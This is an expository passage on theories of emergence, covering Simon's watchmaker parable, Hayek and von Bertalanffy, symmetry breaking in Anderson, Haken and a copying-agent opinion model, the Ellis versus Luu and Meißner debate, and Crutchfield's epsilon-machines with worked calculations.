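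If a watchmaker has a 0.01 chance of being interrupted while adding each part, Tempus's chance of finishing a 1,000-part watch without interruption is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora's chance of finishing a ten-part unit is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That figure is about twice too high. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computing course at MIT, gives a corrected calculation. Let Sₖ be the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble the other k − 1 parts, so

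Sₖ = (1 + Sₖ₋₁) / (1 − p), with S₀ = 0,

which gives

Sₖ = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1] / p.

For Tempus, k is 1,000 and the result is about 2,316,000 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of his 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in all, so he is about 1,970 times as fast. Simon had compared the work each man loses in an interruption, about 100 steps for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But Hora finishes nine out of ten attempts without interruption, and each of those takes ten steps.

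The result depends heavily on p, because hierarchy is a great advantage when a structure is likely to break up before it is finished. If interruptions were ten times rarer, the same formula would give about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, and Tempus would take only about one and a half times as long.

Simon applied the argument to evolution, where molecules or cells come together by chance and may drift apart again. If some intermediate combinations are stable, complex forms can arise much faster, without a planner, and they will be hierarchical. He did not take the numbers seriously as estimates for biology. The argument also does not show that every complex system is hierarchical, and Saltzer suggests the weather and the World Wide Web as exceptions. He adds that Internet addresses do form a hierarchy, but because this lets one office delegate the choice of names to others.

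### Hayek and spontaneous order

Von Bertalanffy's ideas reached the study of human agents through the economist Friedrich Hayek. Lewis reports that Hayek read one of von Bertalanffy's books in 1947 and sent him the manuscript of *The Sensory Order*, a work on psychology, in April 1950. Von Bertalanffy returned comments in June. The book, published in 1952, contains four paragraphs that were missing from a 1945 draft. In them, Hayek argues that a nerve impulse has mental properties only because of its place in a structure of connected impulses. He dismisses the usual talk of wholes and sums as unprofitable until one sees that an order consists of elements and the relations between them.

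Both men also wrote of "spontaneous order". Von Bertalanffy used the phrase for living things, which maintain their own order by drawing matter and energy from their surroundings. Hayek first used it in lectures in Cairo in 1955, and he came to see the economy similarly, as a system with several levels of organisation and properties that its members lack. In a market, people respond to what others offer and buy, and nobody plans the resulting pattern. The market is therefore self-organised, but this does not settle whether anyone could derive the pattern from the traders and their dealings.

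How much Hayek owed to von Bertalanffy is uncertain. Lewis notes that a student essay Hayek wrote in 1920 already contained an idea of emergence, which he got through the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, and thinks von Bertalanffy mainly helped him express it more clearly. The dated drafts and letters are good evidence for this, better than the shared phrase, which Hayek could have arrived at in other ways.

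Von Bertalanffy in turn took the idea of "explanation in principle" from Hayek. Economists can explain in general how markets work, but they cannot predict the price of a particular share on a particular day.

### How much counts as emergent

Von Bertalanffy's definition makes emergence very common, since even mass is not strictly summative. A chair has the mass of its parts, but the mass of an atomic nucleus differs from the total mass of its protons and neutrons because some of their mass becomes binding energy (Artime and De Domenico, 2022, *From the origin of life to pandemics*). If any dependence on relations is enough for emergence, the mass of a nucleus is emergent.

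It is also unclear where summative characteristics end. Von Bertalanffy counted mechanical forces as summative because they combine by a simple rule. But to add two forces we need to know the angle between them, which is a relation, and the rule, which Broad had argued we can learn only from wholes.

The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Hodgson quotes, used a much stricter definition. It is essentially Broad's test, which requires that nobody could deduce the property even in theory. The oscillation of x and y fails this test because we could measure each link by holding one quantity fixed and watching how fast the other changes, and then predict the oscillation before anyone saw it.

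Hodgson argues that emergent properties refute methodological individualism, the doctrine that we can explain all social phenomena in terms of individuals. His conclusion follows if emergent properties are, by definition, ones that the parts cannot fully explain, but not on von Bertalanffy's definition, because an individualist who takes account of the relations between people can accept every constitutive characteristic.

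Von Bertalanffy sometimes claimed more. In a 1950 passage that Lewis quotes, he attributed "autonomy and possession of specific laws" to the levels of reality. Lewis takes him to mean that biological laws are irreducible. In their introduction to a reprint of the 1950 article, Juarrero and Rubino also credit him with recognising something irreducible in the interdependence of parts. Such irreducibility is hard to reconcile with his statement that we can derive the whole from the parts and their relations. His two claims are consistent if autonomy means only that a higher level has a usable theory of its own, like the one for room temperatures. The coupled equations don't support anything stronger.

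### Shared equations

General systems theory was also meant to provide laws that hold across different sciences. Colonies of bacteria, money at compound interest and the number of publications on fruit flies can all grow exponentially, and von Bertalanffy thought such similarities showed that systems follow general laws. Critics replied that the equation for exponential growth is one of the easiest to write down, so its appearance in many places is no more remarkable than the fact that two and two make four for both apples and galaxies. They also warned of empty analogies, such as the idea that a nation is an organism.

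Von Bertalanffy shared the second worry and thought this idea could serve as the foundation of a totalitarian state. He called analogies scientifically worthless and distinguished them from homologies, where the causes differ but the laws have the same form. For example, physicists can treat heat as a flowing substance and get correct equations, although no such substance exists. A homology does not explain a particular case, because that requires knowing the specific causes. But he held that homologies are no accident, because the things that share these laws are all systems of interacting elements.

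His own derivation of the growth laws weakens this reply. For a single quantity that cannot arise from nothing, he wrote the rate of growth as a series:

dQ/dt = a₁Q + a₂Q² + …

If we keep only the first term, growth is exponential. If we keep two, with a₁ positive and a₂ negative, the curve is S-shaped and levels off at −a₁/a₂. He observed that one can reach such laws without any experience of the things they describe. But this means almost any smooth growth from a small beginning will look exponential for a while, so we learn very little about bacteria or publications from the shared curve. The reasons for levelling off also differ. A population runs short of food, while a chemical reaction that speeds itself up runs out of molecules to convert.

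A shared equation is more informative when its consequences are not obvious. In the mathematician Vito Volterra's equations for animal populations, competition between two species for the same resource eventually wipes out the one with the smaller capacity for growth, while predators and prey rise and fall in number but both survive. Competition is in this sense more harmful than predation, and von Bertalanffy suggested that the same might be true in societies. This would follow if some social groups obeyed Volterra's equations, but he gave no evidence that any do. Shared equations can therefore suggest what to look for in a new field, but researchers still have to show that the parts of the system they are studying interact as the equations require. The physicist Hermann Haken later looked for common equations in a narrower class of systems, those about to change from one kind of order to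 another.

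## Emergence as symmetry breaking

A system breaks a symmetry when it settles into one of several states that its rules treat as equivalent. In a small piece of iron, for example, the laws that govern the atoms favour no direction in space, but below a certain temperature the atoms' magnetic fields line up in one direction. Many physicists regard such cases as the clearest examples of emergence, because it is easy to state what the whole has that the laws of its parts lack.

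### Anderson on size

The physicist Philip Anderson made this case in *More Is Different* (1972), a short article that grew out of a 1967 lecture. He accepted what he called reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied constructionism, the view that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the world from them. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but chemists still need their own concepts, and he thought that finding those concepts takes as much inspiration as finding the laws of physics. The word "emergence" does not appear in the article, according to the memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), but Anderson used it when he looked back on the article in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Philip W Anderson*.

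Anderson's main example was ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. A molecule of this shape has an electric dipole moment, which means one end is negative and the other positive. As a student, Anderson had learned that no stationary state, meaning one that does not change with time, can have a dipole moment, because the laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and a stationary state must be as symmetrical as the laws.

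The two facts are compatible because the pyramid is not a stationary state. The nitrogen atom passes through the triangle of hydrogen atoms by quantum tunnelling, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal combination of both pyramids and has no dipole moment.

Anderson then considered heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape as ammonia and twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should invert in theory, but nobody has observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts in practice. Living things make sugar of only one handedness, but a chemist who synthesises it from simpler substances gets equal numbers of both, so the symmetry still holds on average. In some crystals, all the cells have dipole moments that point the same way. The opposite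 arrangement has exactly the same energy, but the crystal would need longer than the age of the universe to reach it unaided.

The laws are the same in all these cases, but larger systems stay in a lopsided state for longer. To predict what a large enough system will do, a physicist has to ignore the symmetrical state and work with the lopsided one.

It is less clear how much Anderson meant to deny. He pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, thirty years before they did. So the derivation was hard, but they did find it. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) finds a tension in Anderson's article, which accepts reductionism but also gives strong arguments against it. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, answer that Anderson never calls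 the higher-level concepts impossible to deduce in principle, so he is a weak emergentist. Their reading fits the text better, because he denies only that having the laws means being able to rebuild the world from them.

### Haken's order parameters

An order parameter is a collective variable that is zero in the disordered state and non-zero in the ordered one. Physicists first used the idea for materials such as magnets, where the order parameter is the magnetisation. From about 1970 Hermann Haken extended it to systems that need a constant supply of energy, in a field he named synergetics. A thin layer of fluid heated from below is one such system. Artime and De Domenico use it to illustrate emergence, because the still fluid suddenly organises itself into a regular pattern of rolling cells.

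Haken's favourite example was the laser. When the energy supply is weak, a laser's atoms emit light independently, as in a lamp. Above a threshold, one light wave grows strong enough to make the atoms emit in step with it, and their light strengthens the wave. The strength of the wave is the order parameter.

He explained why one variable can be enough to describe so many atoms. Near the threshold, a few quantities change slowly and all the others adjust to them quickly. Let q be a slow quantity and s a fast one, with

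dq/dt = aq − qs

ds/dt = −cs + q²,

where c is much larger than a. Before q has had time to change much, s settles close to q²/c. We can put this value into the first equation, which leaves

dq/dt = aq − q³/c.

Haken called this the slaving principle, because s now follows q. If a is negative, q always decays to zero. If a is positive, zero becomes unstable and q settles at √(ac) or −√(ac). With a = 0.1 and c = 10, these values are 1 and −1. Such a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run behaviours is called a bifurcation. Replacing q with −q leaves the equation unchanged but turns each of the new states into the other.

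The order parameter q and the fast quantity s influence each other, despite the term "slaving", since q would grow without limit without s. The principle is that fast quantities follow slow ones. Simon's building is a simple case, because the temperatures of the cubicles in a room even out quickly and then follow the room's slowly changing average. Haken's method is therefore a form of coarse-graining, and it is reliable only where the slow and fast quantities change at very different rates, as they do near a threshold.

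### The copying agents solved

In the copying model, the chosen agent picks +1 with probability P = ½[1 + tanh(bm)], where m is the group's average opinion and b the copying strength. Its new opinion is therefore P − (1 − P) = tanh(bm) on average, and its old opinion was m on average. Since it is one agent in N, its choice changes the group's average by (tanh(bm) − m)/N on average. If we measure time in rounds of N choices, so that each agent chooses about once per round, a very large group follows

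dm/dt = tanh(bm) − m.

The average stops changing when

m = tanh(bm).

One solution is always m = 0, an even split. The curve tanh(bm) has slope b at zero and then flattens. If b is 1 or less, the curve stays below the line m for positive m, so there is no other solution. If b is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line and crosses it later, which gives two more solutions, one on each side of zero. At b = 1.2 they are +0.66 and −0.66, so about 83 per cent of the agents agree.

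Near zero the equation is approximately dm/dt = (b − 1)m. A small imbalance shrinks if b is below 1 and grows if b is above it, so the even split loses its stability exactly where the new solutions appear. For b slightly above 1, keeping one more term of tanh gives

dm/dt = (b − 1)m − b³m³/3,

which has the same form as Haken's equation. It puts the new solutions near ±√[3(b − 1)/b³]. At b = 1.01, where copying is only one per cent stronger than the threshold, m already settles near 0.17.

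The agents break the symmetry between the two opinions. Swapping the labels +1 and −1 everywhere leaves the rule and an evenly split group unchanged, but it turns a group at +0.66 into a group at −0.66.

If the group starts evenly split, the random draws determine which side it settles on. A small initial lead makes that side more likely to win but does not guarantee it. With fifty agents and b = 1.2, a group that starts at 26 to 24 in favour of +1 settles on that side first with a probability of about 0.55, and one that starts at 30 to 20 does so with a probability of about 0.72. The same proportional lead has a larger effect in a larger group, because the random draws average out. With 5,000 agents, a start at 52 per cent leads to the +1 side with a probability of about 0.9. If the agents have a built-in preference for one option, as most language models in such experiments do, the exact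 symmetry is absent from the start.

A finite group does not stay on its side for ever. To change sides it has to pass through an even split, and the long-run probability of each value of m is proportional to

W(m) · exp(bNm²/2) · cosh(bm),

where W(m) is the number of different lists of opinions with that average. W(m) is largest for an even split, and the other two factors are largest for full agreement. In a group of fifty at b = 1.2, the most likely split is 43 to 7, and it is only about six times as likely as an even one. In a group of 500, the most likely split is about 300,000 times as likely as an even one. The average time between reversals in a large group is approximately

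T = 33 · exp(0.024N) rounds.

If a round takes one second, a group of 50 changes sides about every two minutes, a group of 500 about every two months, and a group of 1,000 about every 30,000 years. The agents and their rule are identical in all three groups. Anderson's molecules show the same pattern, although they change sides by quantum tunnelling rather than random draws.

### Is broken symmetry necessary?

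McKenzie observes that writers have linked emergence with order, discontinuities and several other features, but have not established that any of them is necessary or sufficient for a new property. Counterexamples show that symmetry breaking is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Water boils without breaking a symmetry, because a liquid and a gas each look the same, on average, at every place and in every direction. Liquid water can even become vapour without boiling if the pressure is raised, the water is heated past about 374 °C and the pressure is then lowered. Yet boiling is a standard example of a collective change that no single molecule undergoes. Counting magnetisation as emergent but not boiling would be odd, because the two follow the same mathematical laws close to their critical points, as Rizi (2025) points out in *What is emergence, after all?*. A defender of the symmetry-breaking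 account might answer that dense and thin regions then correspond to up and down in a magnet, so there is an approximate symmetry to break. But the forces between water molecules have no such symmetry. It appears only in the large-scale description, so it would itself need explaining.

Random networks provide a simpler case, which Rizi also discusses. Take a very large number of points and link each pair with the same small probability, so that a point has c links on average. If c is less than 1, every connected cluster contains a negligible share of the points. If c is greater than 1, a single giant cluster contains a share S that satisfies

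S = 1 − exp(−cS),

because a point lies outside the giant cluster only if none of its links leads there. At c = 1.2 the share is about 0.31. S is an order parameter with a sharp threshold at 1, just like m, but there is no second solution that mirrors it and no choice between equivalent states.

Topological order is a counterexample from quantum physics. Some very cold, thin layers of electrons have several distinct phases with the same symmetry. *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence* (Ellis, 2020) quotes the physicist Thomas Kvorning, who explains that no microscope could tell these phases apart. They differ in how the quantum states of distant particles depend on one another.

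Anderson did not claim that symmetry breaking explains every new property. He suggested that life needs structures such as DNA, which are regular but also carry information, and he left open whether life requires any further symmetry breaking. For higher-level sciences, he thought we should talk about increasing complication instead of decreasing symmetry.

### Is it sufficient?

A pencil balanced on its point breaks a symmetry when it falls, but hardly anyone would call the fall emergent. No direction is special, and a tiny push determines which way the pencil falls. Near the upright position, its tilt grows in the same way as a small imbalance among agents that strongly copy one another.

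Anderson's later definition does not by itself exclude the pencil. In a 1991 article in a magazine of the American Institute of Physics, he described broken symmetry as something that "a large collection of simple objects" can do, and a pencil is a large collection of atoms. The interactions between those atoms only keep the pencil rigid, however, and a single rigid rod would fall in the same way. We can exclude the pencil by requiring that the interactions between the parts produce the lopsided state, but then we identify emergence in large part by the interactions rather than by the broken symmetry.

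Moon and LaRock (2017), in *On emergence from the perspective of physical science*, try to turn the link into a general thesis, which they state as three conjectures:

- A system whose parts belong to the whole, while the whole does not belong to any part, can have new properties at the large scale.
- Spontaneous symmetry breaking is such a property, and laws and properties at the small scale cannot explain it.
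- Hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its history, accompanies every phase transition, a claim they take from Yuri Mnyukh.

The relation in the first conjecture is also called a broken symmetry, but it holds between any heap and its stones and has little to do with symmetry breaking in magnets.

Moon and LaRock argue for the second conjecture on the grounds that the equation for the atoms does not determine which symmetry the magnet will have. Determining it also requires the principle that a system moves towards its state of lowest energy, which they regard as an independent axiom. But they also describe this principle as a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists have long tried to derive from the statistics of the parts. The copying agents show that symmetry breaking does not always need an extra principle. They have no energy to minimise,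 and the solutions at ±0.66 follow from their rule alone.

Moon and LaRock think that showing hysteresis to be new and emergent would establish the second conjecture, and they hope to prove it this way. The agents also show hysteresis. Suppose we add a constant h to bm in the agents' rule, to represent outside pressure towards +1. At b = 1.2, a very large group on the −1 side stays there until h exceeds about 0.056, then moves to the +1 side and remains there even if the pressure is removed. Its opinion at h = 0 therefore depends on its past. We can calculate all of this from the rule, so hysteresis on its own is not evidence that the small-scale laws have failed.

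Moon and LaRock also discuss the physicist Pierre Curie's principle that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. They think the asymmetry comes from the large scale, but in the copying model it comes from the sequence of random draws, which is a fact about individual agents. Over many runs from an even start, half the groups end on each side, like the chemist's mixture of left-handed and right-handed sugar. They do not prove any of the three conjectures.

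### The infinite limit

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system breaks a symmetry permanently, and no real magnet or crowd is infinite. Even a group of 1,000 agents eventually changes sides, so its average opinion over a long enough time is zero. The group stays at +0.66 or −0.66 forever only if we let the number of agents, N, go to infinity before averaging over time.

The philosopher John Earman has proposed that an effect is not physically genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealisations used to describe it. By this standard, symmetry breaking might be a product of the mathematics. Anderson, by contrast, thought the infinite limit was essential. He argued that the shape of an atomic nucleus is exactly defined only for infinitely many particles. To compute it from the fundamental laws, we would have to solve that infinite case and then apply the answer to a real nucleus,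 and he considered both steps impossible.

Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, argued in *Less is Different* (2011) that emergence and deduction are compatible. He defines emergent behaviour as new and robust compared with that of the parts. Physicists can often deduce it by letting the number of parts, N, go to infinity, but a weaker but still striking version appears when N is finite, and that version is the physically real one. Anderson's nucleus fits this account, since Anderson described it as only approaching the behaviour of a large body. Temperature is similar, since according to Rizi the temperature of N particles is uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is ten per cent for a hundred particles and negligible for a cup of tea.

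Quantum mechanics makes Butterfield's answer harder to apply. In 2013 the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman noted that in typical models the lowest-energy state is symmetrical for every finite N and loses its symmetry only in the limit. Finite systems then seem to have no weaker version of symmetry breaking. Anderson's ammonia example raises the same problem, because in theory even a large molecule should have a symmetrical lowest-energy state.

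Landsman's solution is that no real system is perfectly isolated. Consider a molecule with two mirror-image shapes. Let Δ measure the strength of tunnelling between them, and let ε measure the slight difference in energy that some stray influence makes. In the lowest state, the probability of finding the molecule in the favoured shape is

½[1 + ε/√(ε² + Δ²)].

If ε is a hundredth of Δ, this probability is 0.505, so the state is almost symmetrical. If tunnelling becomes 10,000 times weaker and the stray influence stays the same, the probability rises to 0.99998. In the models Landsman considered, tunnelling weakens exponentially as N grows, so an influence far too weak to matter in a small system can make a large one lopsided.

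Butterfield's position is convincing for the copying agents, because an imbalance can last 30,000 years in a finite system. Landsman shows that the position can also hold for quantum systems, provided we include their surroundings. The infinite limit is then a convenient way to describe something that lasts a very long time, and the only idealisation is that it lasts for ever.

### Ellis against Luu and Meißner

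The nuclear physicists Luu and Meißner argued against strong emergence on the basis of effective field theories. Such theories leave out whatever is too small or too energetic to matter for the problem. In the 1930s, for example, Enrico Fermi described the decay of a neutron as an event at a single point. His theory leaves out the W boson, the heavy particle that carries the interaction, but it works until energies approach the boson's mass. Luu and Meißner claimed that anything an effective field theory predicts can in principle be deduced from the level below.

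Ellis, a mathematician and cosmologist, replied that this fails for most solids, because solids break symmetries. Let T be the microscopic theory, S a symmetry operation such as shifting everything sideways, and C the coarse-graining that leads to the large-scale theory. Suppose that T has the symmetry, so that S(T) = T, and that it makes no difference whether we apply S before or after C. Then

S(C(T)) = C(S(T)) = C(T),

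and the large-scale theory has the symmetry too. But a crystal does not look the same after an arbitrary shift. Ellis concludes that physicists have to add a symmetry-breaking term to the microscopic theory, and that they can find this term only from what they know about the crystal. He counts this as strong emergence, and as downward causation by the crystal on its electrons. He describes the argument as indicative and not as a formal proof.

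Ellis's algebra is correct, but it applies to theories, and the broken symmetry is a property of a state. With the copying agents, T is the rule, S swaps the two opinions, C replaces the list of opinions with m, and all of his assumptions hold. The large-scale law, dm/dt = tanh(bm) − m, has the symmetry, as his argument requires. When b is above 1, its stable solutions lack that symmetry, even though nothing has been added to the rule.

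Ellis could answer that this misses his point. He accepts that the formation of a crystal is weak emergence, and his claim is about the properties a crystal has once it exists, such as how well it conducts electricity. The agents have a counterpart to this as well. Suppose that a group at b = 1.2 has settled on the +1 side, and let u be a small departure of m from 0.66. Then

du/dt = −0.32u − 0.54u².

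This law lacks the original symmetry, because u and −u behave differently. Ellis says one must take this sort of modified theory from the large scale. But both numbers come from the agents' rule. Only the fact that the group is on the +1 side comes from its history.

He also claims that the symmetry-breaking variable cannot even in principle be expressed in microscopic terms, because every microscopic variable respects the symmetry. But the agents' individual opinions do change sign when we swap the labels, although their rule does not change. The claim also seems false for a crystal, since an atom's position changes if we shift everything sideways, and the lattice is the arrangement of the atoms' average positions.

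In a more technical reply, *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020), Luu and Meißner point out that some of the best effective theories are built on broken symmetry. When a system breaks a continuous symmetry, a theorem by Jeffrey Goldstone implies that it has waves that take very little energy to excite if they are long enough. In a crystal these are sound waves, which physicists can treat as particles called phonons. In nuclear physics, particles called pions play the same role. (The copying agents have no such waves, because no continuous series of equivalent states connects +0.66 and −0.66.) A 2024 textbook, *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry*, covers these theories. Ellis had some excuse, however, because Luu and Meißner's first paper stated that an emergent phenomenon has the same symmetries as its constituents, and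 mentioned only in passing that the symmetries can appear in a different form.

Ellis distinguishes symmetry breaking at the microscopic level, which he thinks produces only weak emergence, from symmetry breaking that occurs as a large structure forms. Luu and Meißner reject this distinction because in every case the mechanism is local and the broken symmetry belongs to the whole system. They also deny that topological effects are beyond what effective theories can describe, since these theories already describe some of them, including the quantum Hall effect. Their reply addresses early versions of Ellis's paper, which he later rewrote extensively.

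Ellis is more convincing when he describes how physicists work. He quotes the Nobel laureate Anthony Leggett, who called supposed derivations of the properties of solids from microscopic principles "almost all bogus". Leggett thought nobody had come close to deriving even Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, without assumptions that only someone who already knew the answer would make. Another laureate, Robert Laughlin, used to ask his graduate students to deduce superfluidity, the flow of a liquid without friction, from first principles, which he considered impossible.

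Luu and Meißner admit that physicists look to experiments for hints, but they see nothing wrong with this. A derivation found with the help of a hint still shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, provided that every step is valid. Leggett objects that many of the steps are not valid, which is a more serious problem for reductionists than the use of hints.

The two sides also disagree about what would count as a test. Luu and Meißner had compared strong emergence to astrology because it made no testable predictions. Ellis responded by predicting that no nuclear or particle physicist will ever derive high-temperature superconductivity strictly from the bottom up. A successful derivation would refute him, although he could dispute whether it was strictly bottom-up. Continued failure would be weak evidence for his view, since the problem might just be hard. Luu and Meißner cite the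 Hoyle state, an excited form of the carbon nucleus, as a problem that looked intractable until 2011, when physicists calculated it from the interactions of its constituents. *Artificial versus Natural Atoms* (2026) reviews calculations that start from the basic quantum equation for many particles and arrive at ordered arrangements with broken symmetry. These results do not settle the case of high-temperature superconductors, but they show that broken symmetry does not in itself prevent deduction.

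### Undecidable properties

Mile Gu and colleagues looked for a stronger obstacle in *More Really Is Different* (2009). They studied the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down and interact with their neighbours. With suitable interactions, the lowest-energy arrangement can represent a computation. Each row of spins stands for one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. The energy is lowest when each row follows correctly from the one before, so the lowest-energy pattern records the automaton's history.

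Some automata can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of these automata. Gu and colleagues used these results to show that no general method, even with unlimited computing power, can work out certain large-scale properties of an infinite grid, such as its magnetisation, from a description of the interactions.

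Unlike a broken symmetry, this result limits what one can deduce from complete knowledge of the parts. It is still not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because the interactions fix the energy of every arrangement and the grid needs no additional law. The result also depends on the infinite limit in a way that the copying agents do not, because a computer could in principle check every arrangement of a finite grid. Like the theorem Huneman borrowed for his account, it applies to a whole family of systems, so it does not show that the magnetisation of any particular grid is impossible to calculate.

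## Crutchfield's computational account

Huneman turned to the physicist James Crutchfield for a way to separate structured processes from random ones. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) starts from an observer who records a system's behaviour and tries to predict what it will do next. Crutchfield measures the behaviour's structure by how much the observer has to remember in order to predict as well as possible.

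### Patterns and who uses them

Crutchfield complains that "something new appears" describes almost any system that changes over time, so a definition of emergence has to say what is new and for whom. In deterministic chaos, for example, a simple rule produces behaviour that looks random. The rule leads from each state to exactly one next state, so the behaviour is unpredictable only for an observer who cannot measure the starting state precisely enough or do the calculation.

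Crutchfield uses the term "pattern formation" for cases in which someone outside the system recognises the pattern. The rolling cells in a heated fluid are one example. Order parameters are another, because physicists have to think of a suitable variable before they can check it against measurements. Crutchfield compares such an observer to someone who receives coded messages and already has the codebook, so that any message not in the book seems like noise. Chemists once denied that there were patterns in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture that oscillates and forms spiral waves, although it behaved the same way before and after they changed their minds.

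In Crutchfield's terms, emergence is intrinsic when the system itself uses the pattern, whether or not an outside observer notices it. In his example of a market, traders use prices to decide what to produce and which shares to hold, and their combined decisions determine the prices. In an efficient market, prices reflect all available information, so a trader who sees only the price can act on facts that only other people know.

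The copying agents meet part of this description, because each agent responds to the group's average opinion, m, whenever the copying strength b is above zero. But Crutchfield also requires that the pattern give the system a new ability to process information, and agents that choose between two equally good options gain nothing by agreeing. They could gain if one option were better and each agent had a weak hint about which. If 51 agents each pick the better option with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability of about 0.93. An agent that waits to see the majority opinion can then choose much better than it could alone.

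The market may be a poor example of such a benefit. McCauley (2004), in *Making dynamic modelling effective in economics*, argues that financial data show no sign of equilibrium, so there is no well-defined "value" for a price to reflect. Traders who buy because prices are rising can also inflate a bubble. They still act on a pattern they jointly produced, so in one sense the market uses the pattern. But if McCauley is right, Crutchfield would have to show, rather than assume, that the pattern makes the market better at something.

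### Building an epsilon-machine

Suppose that a device prints a series of 0s and 1s. After a 1, it chooses the next symbol by tossing a fair coin, and after a 0, it always prints 1. The series is random but never contains two 0s in a row. An observer who sees only the printout can work out how it behaves by comparing what follows different pasts:

| Last two symbols | Next two are 01 | Next two are 10 | Next two are 11 |
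|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The pasts 01 and 11 give the same probabilities, so there is no reason to distinguish them. Longer pasts and longer futures lead to the same grouping. Crutchfield calls each group a causal state. Two pasts x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

for every possible future. This device has two causal states, A for all pasts that end in 1 and B for all pasts that end in 0.

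Next, the observer works out the transitions between the states. From A, the device prints 1 and stays in A half of the time, and otherwise prints 0 and moves to B. From B, it always prints 1 and returns to A. The states and transitions together form the epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts the series as well as its past allows. Since the device enters B only from A, and does so half of the time, it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B.

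Two numbers summarise the machine. The entropy rate h is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, where a fair coin toss counts as one bit and a certain outcome as zero:

h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.67 bits per symbol.

The statistical complexity C is the average information needed to specify the current causal state:

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

The same method gives quite different results for a fair coin and for a series that alternates between 0 and 1:

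| Series | Causal states | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

With a fair coin, every past gives the same predictions, so the observer has nothing to remember. With the alternating series, the observer must remember one bit to predict each symbol without error. A constant series has h = 0 and C = 0. Complexity is therefore low for very simple order and for pure randomness, and can be higher in between.

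An older measure, the Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given series. It treats a long series of coin tosses as very complex, because no program much shorter than the series can reproduce it. For a series of L symbols, the two measures are roughly related by

K ≈ C + hL.

For a thousand symbols of the series without two 0s in a row, about 667 bits of K record coin tosses, and only about one bit reflects the memory that the series requires. Subtracting the randomness in this way gives Huneman the distinction he needed between a random string and a structured one, but it does not yet define emergence. The device has a C of 0.92 because somebody built a rule into it, so having that C doesn't require anything to have emerged.

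### Models that outgrow their class

Crutchfield links emergence to what happens when an observer's models become too large. In one of his examples, a device has two internal states, A and B, that the observer cannot see. In A, it always prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either prints 1 and stays there or prints 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. The resulting series also never has two 0s in a row, but it is much harder to model.

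Whenever the device prints a 0, the observer knows that it has returned to A. Each 1 after that makes it more likely that the device has moved on to B. After n 1s in a row, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is

n / [2(n + 1)],

which is 0 immediately after a 0, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, getting ever closer to 1/2. Every value of n gives a different prediction, so there are infinitely many causal states. The observer can't write them all down, but can replace them with a counter that goes up by one at each 1 and returns to zero at each 0.

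This example also shows that an epsilon-machine need not be the simplest machine that could have produced a series. The device has two equally likely states and so needs one bit of memory, while C is about 2.7 bits. The observer must store more because the symbols only partly reveal the device's state.

Crutchfield's main example is the onset of chaos in the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new number:

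x → r·x·(1 − x).

The observer writes down 1 when x is above one half and 0 when it is below. At r = 3.3, x settles into alternating between about 0.48 and 0.82, so the record alternates between 0 and 1, and C is 1. At r = 3.5, x cycles through four values, and C is 2. At r = 3.56, it cycles through eight, and C is 3. The doublings come at ever smaller increases in r, and infinitely many occur before r reaches about 3.57, where chaos begins. At r = 4, the record is statistically the same as a series of coin tosses, and C returns to zero.

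When Crutchfield reconstructed the epsilon-machine at the onset of chaos, he found 47 states. Using longer stretches of the record only added more, with no sign of a limit. But the growing machines had a regular structure, which he could reproduce with two strings, P and Q, and a rule for copying them. At the start, P is 0 and Q is 1. At each step, the new P consists of two copies of the old Q, and the new Q consists of the old Q followed by the old P:

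| Step | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

The strings double in length at each step, but the rule stays the same. A machine with a fixed number of states can't follow the rule forever, because it would run out of memory. A machine with an unlimited stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible, can. It is more powerful than any machine with a fixed number of states, but less powerful than a general-purpose computer.

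Crutchfield calls this move to a new class of models "innovation". He uses it to explain how anyone can discover something new when they can describe it only in the language they already have. An observer has limited memory, which will eventually run out if better predictions keep requiring more states. The observer can instead look for regularities among the states and build a new kind of model from them. Otherwise, the observer will mistake part of the order for noise. As Crutchfield remarks, houseflies and humans live in the same environment, so this may not matter much.

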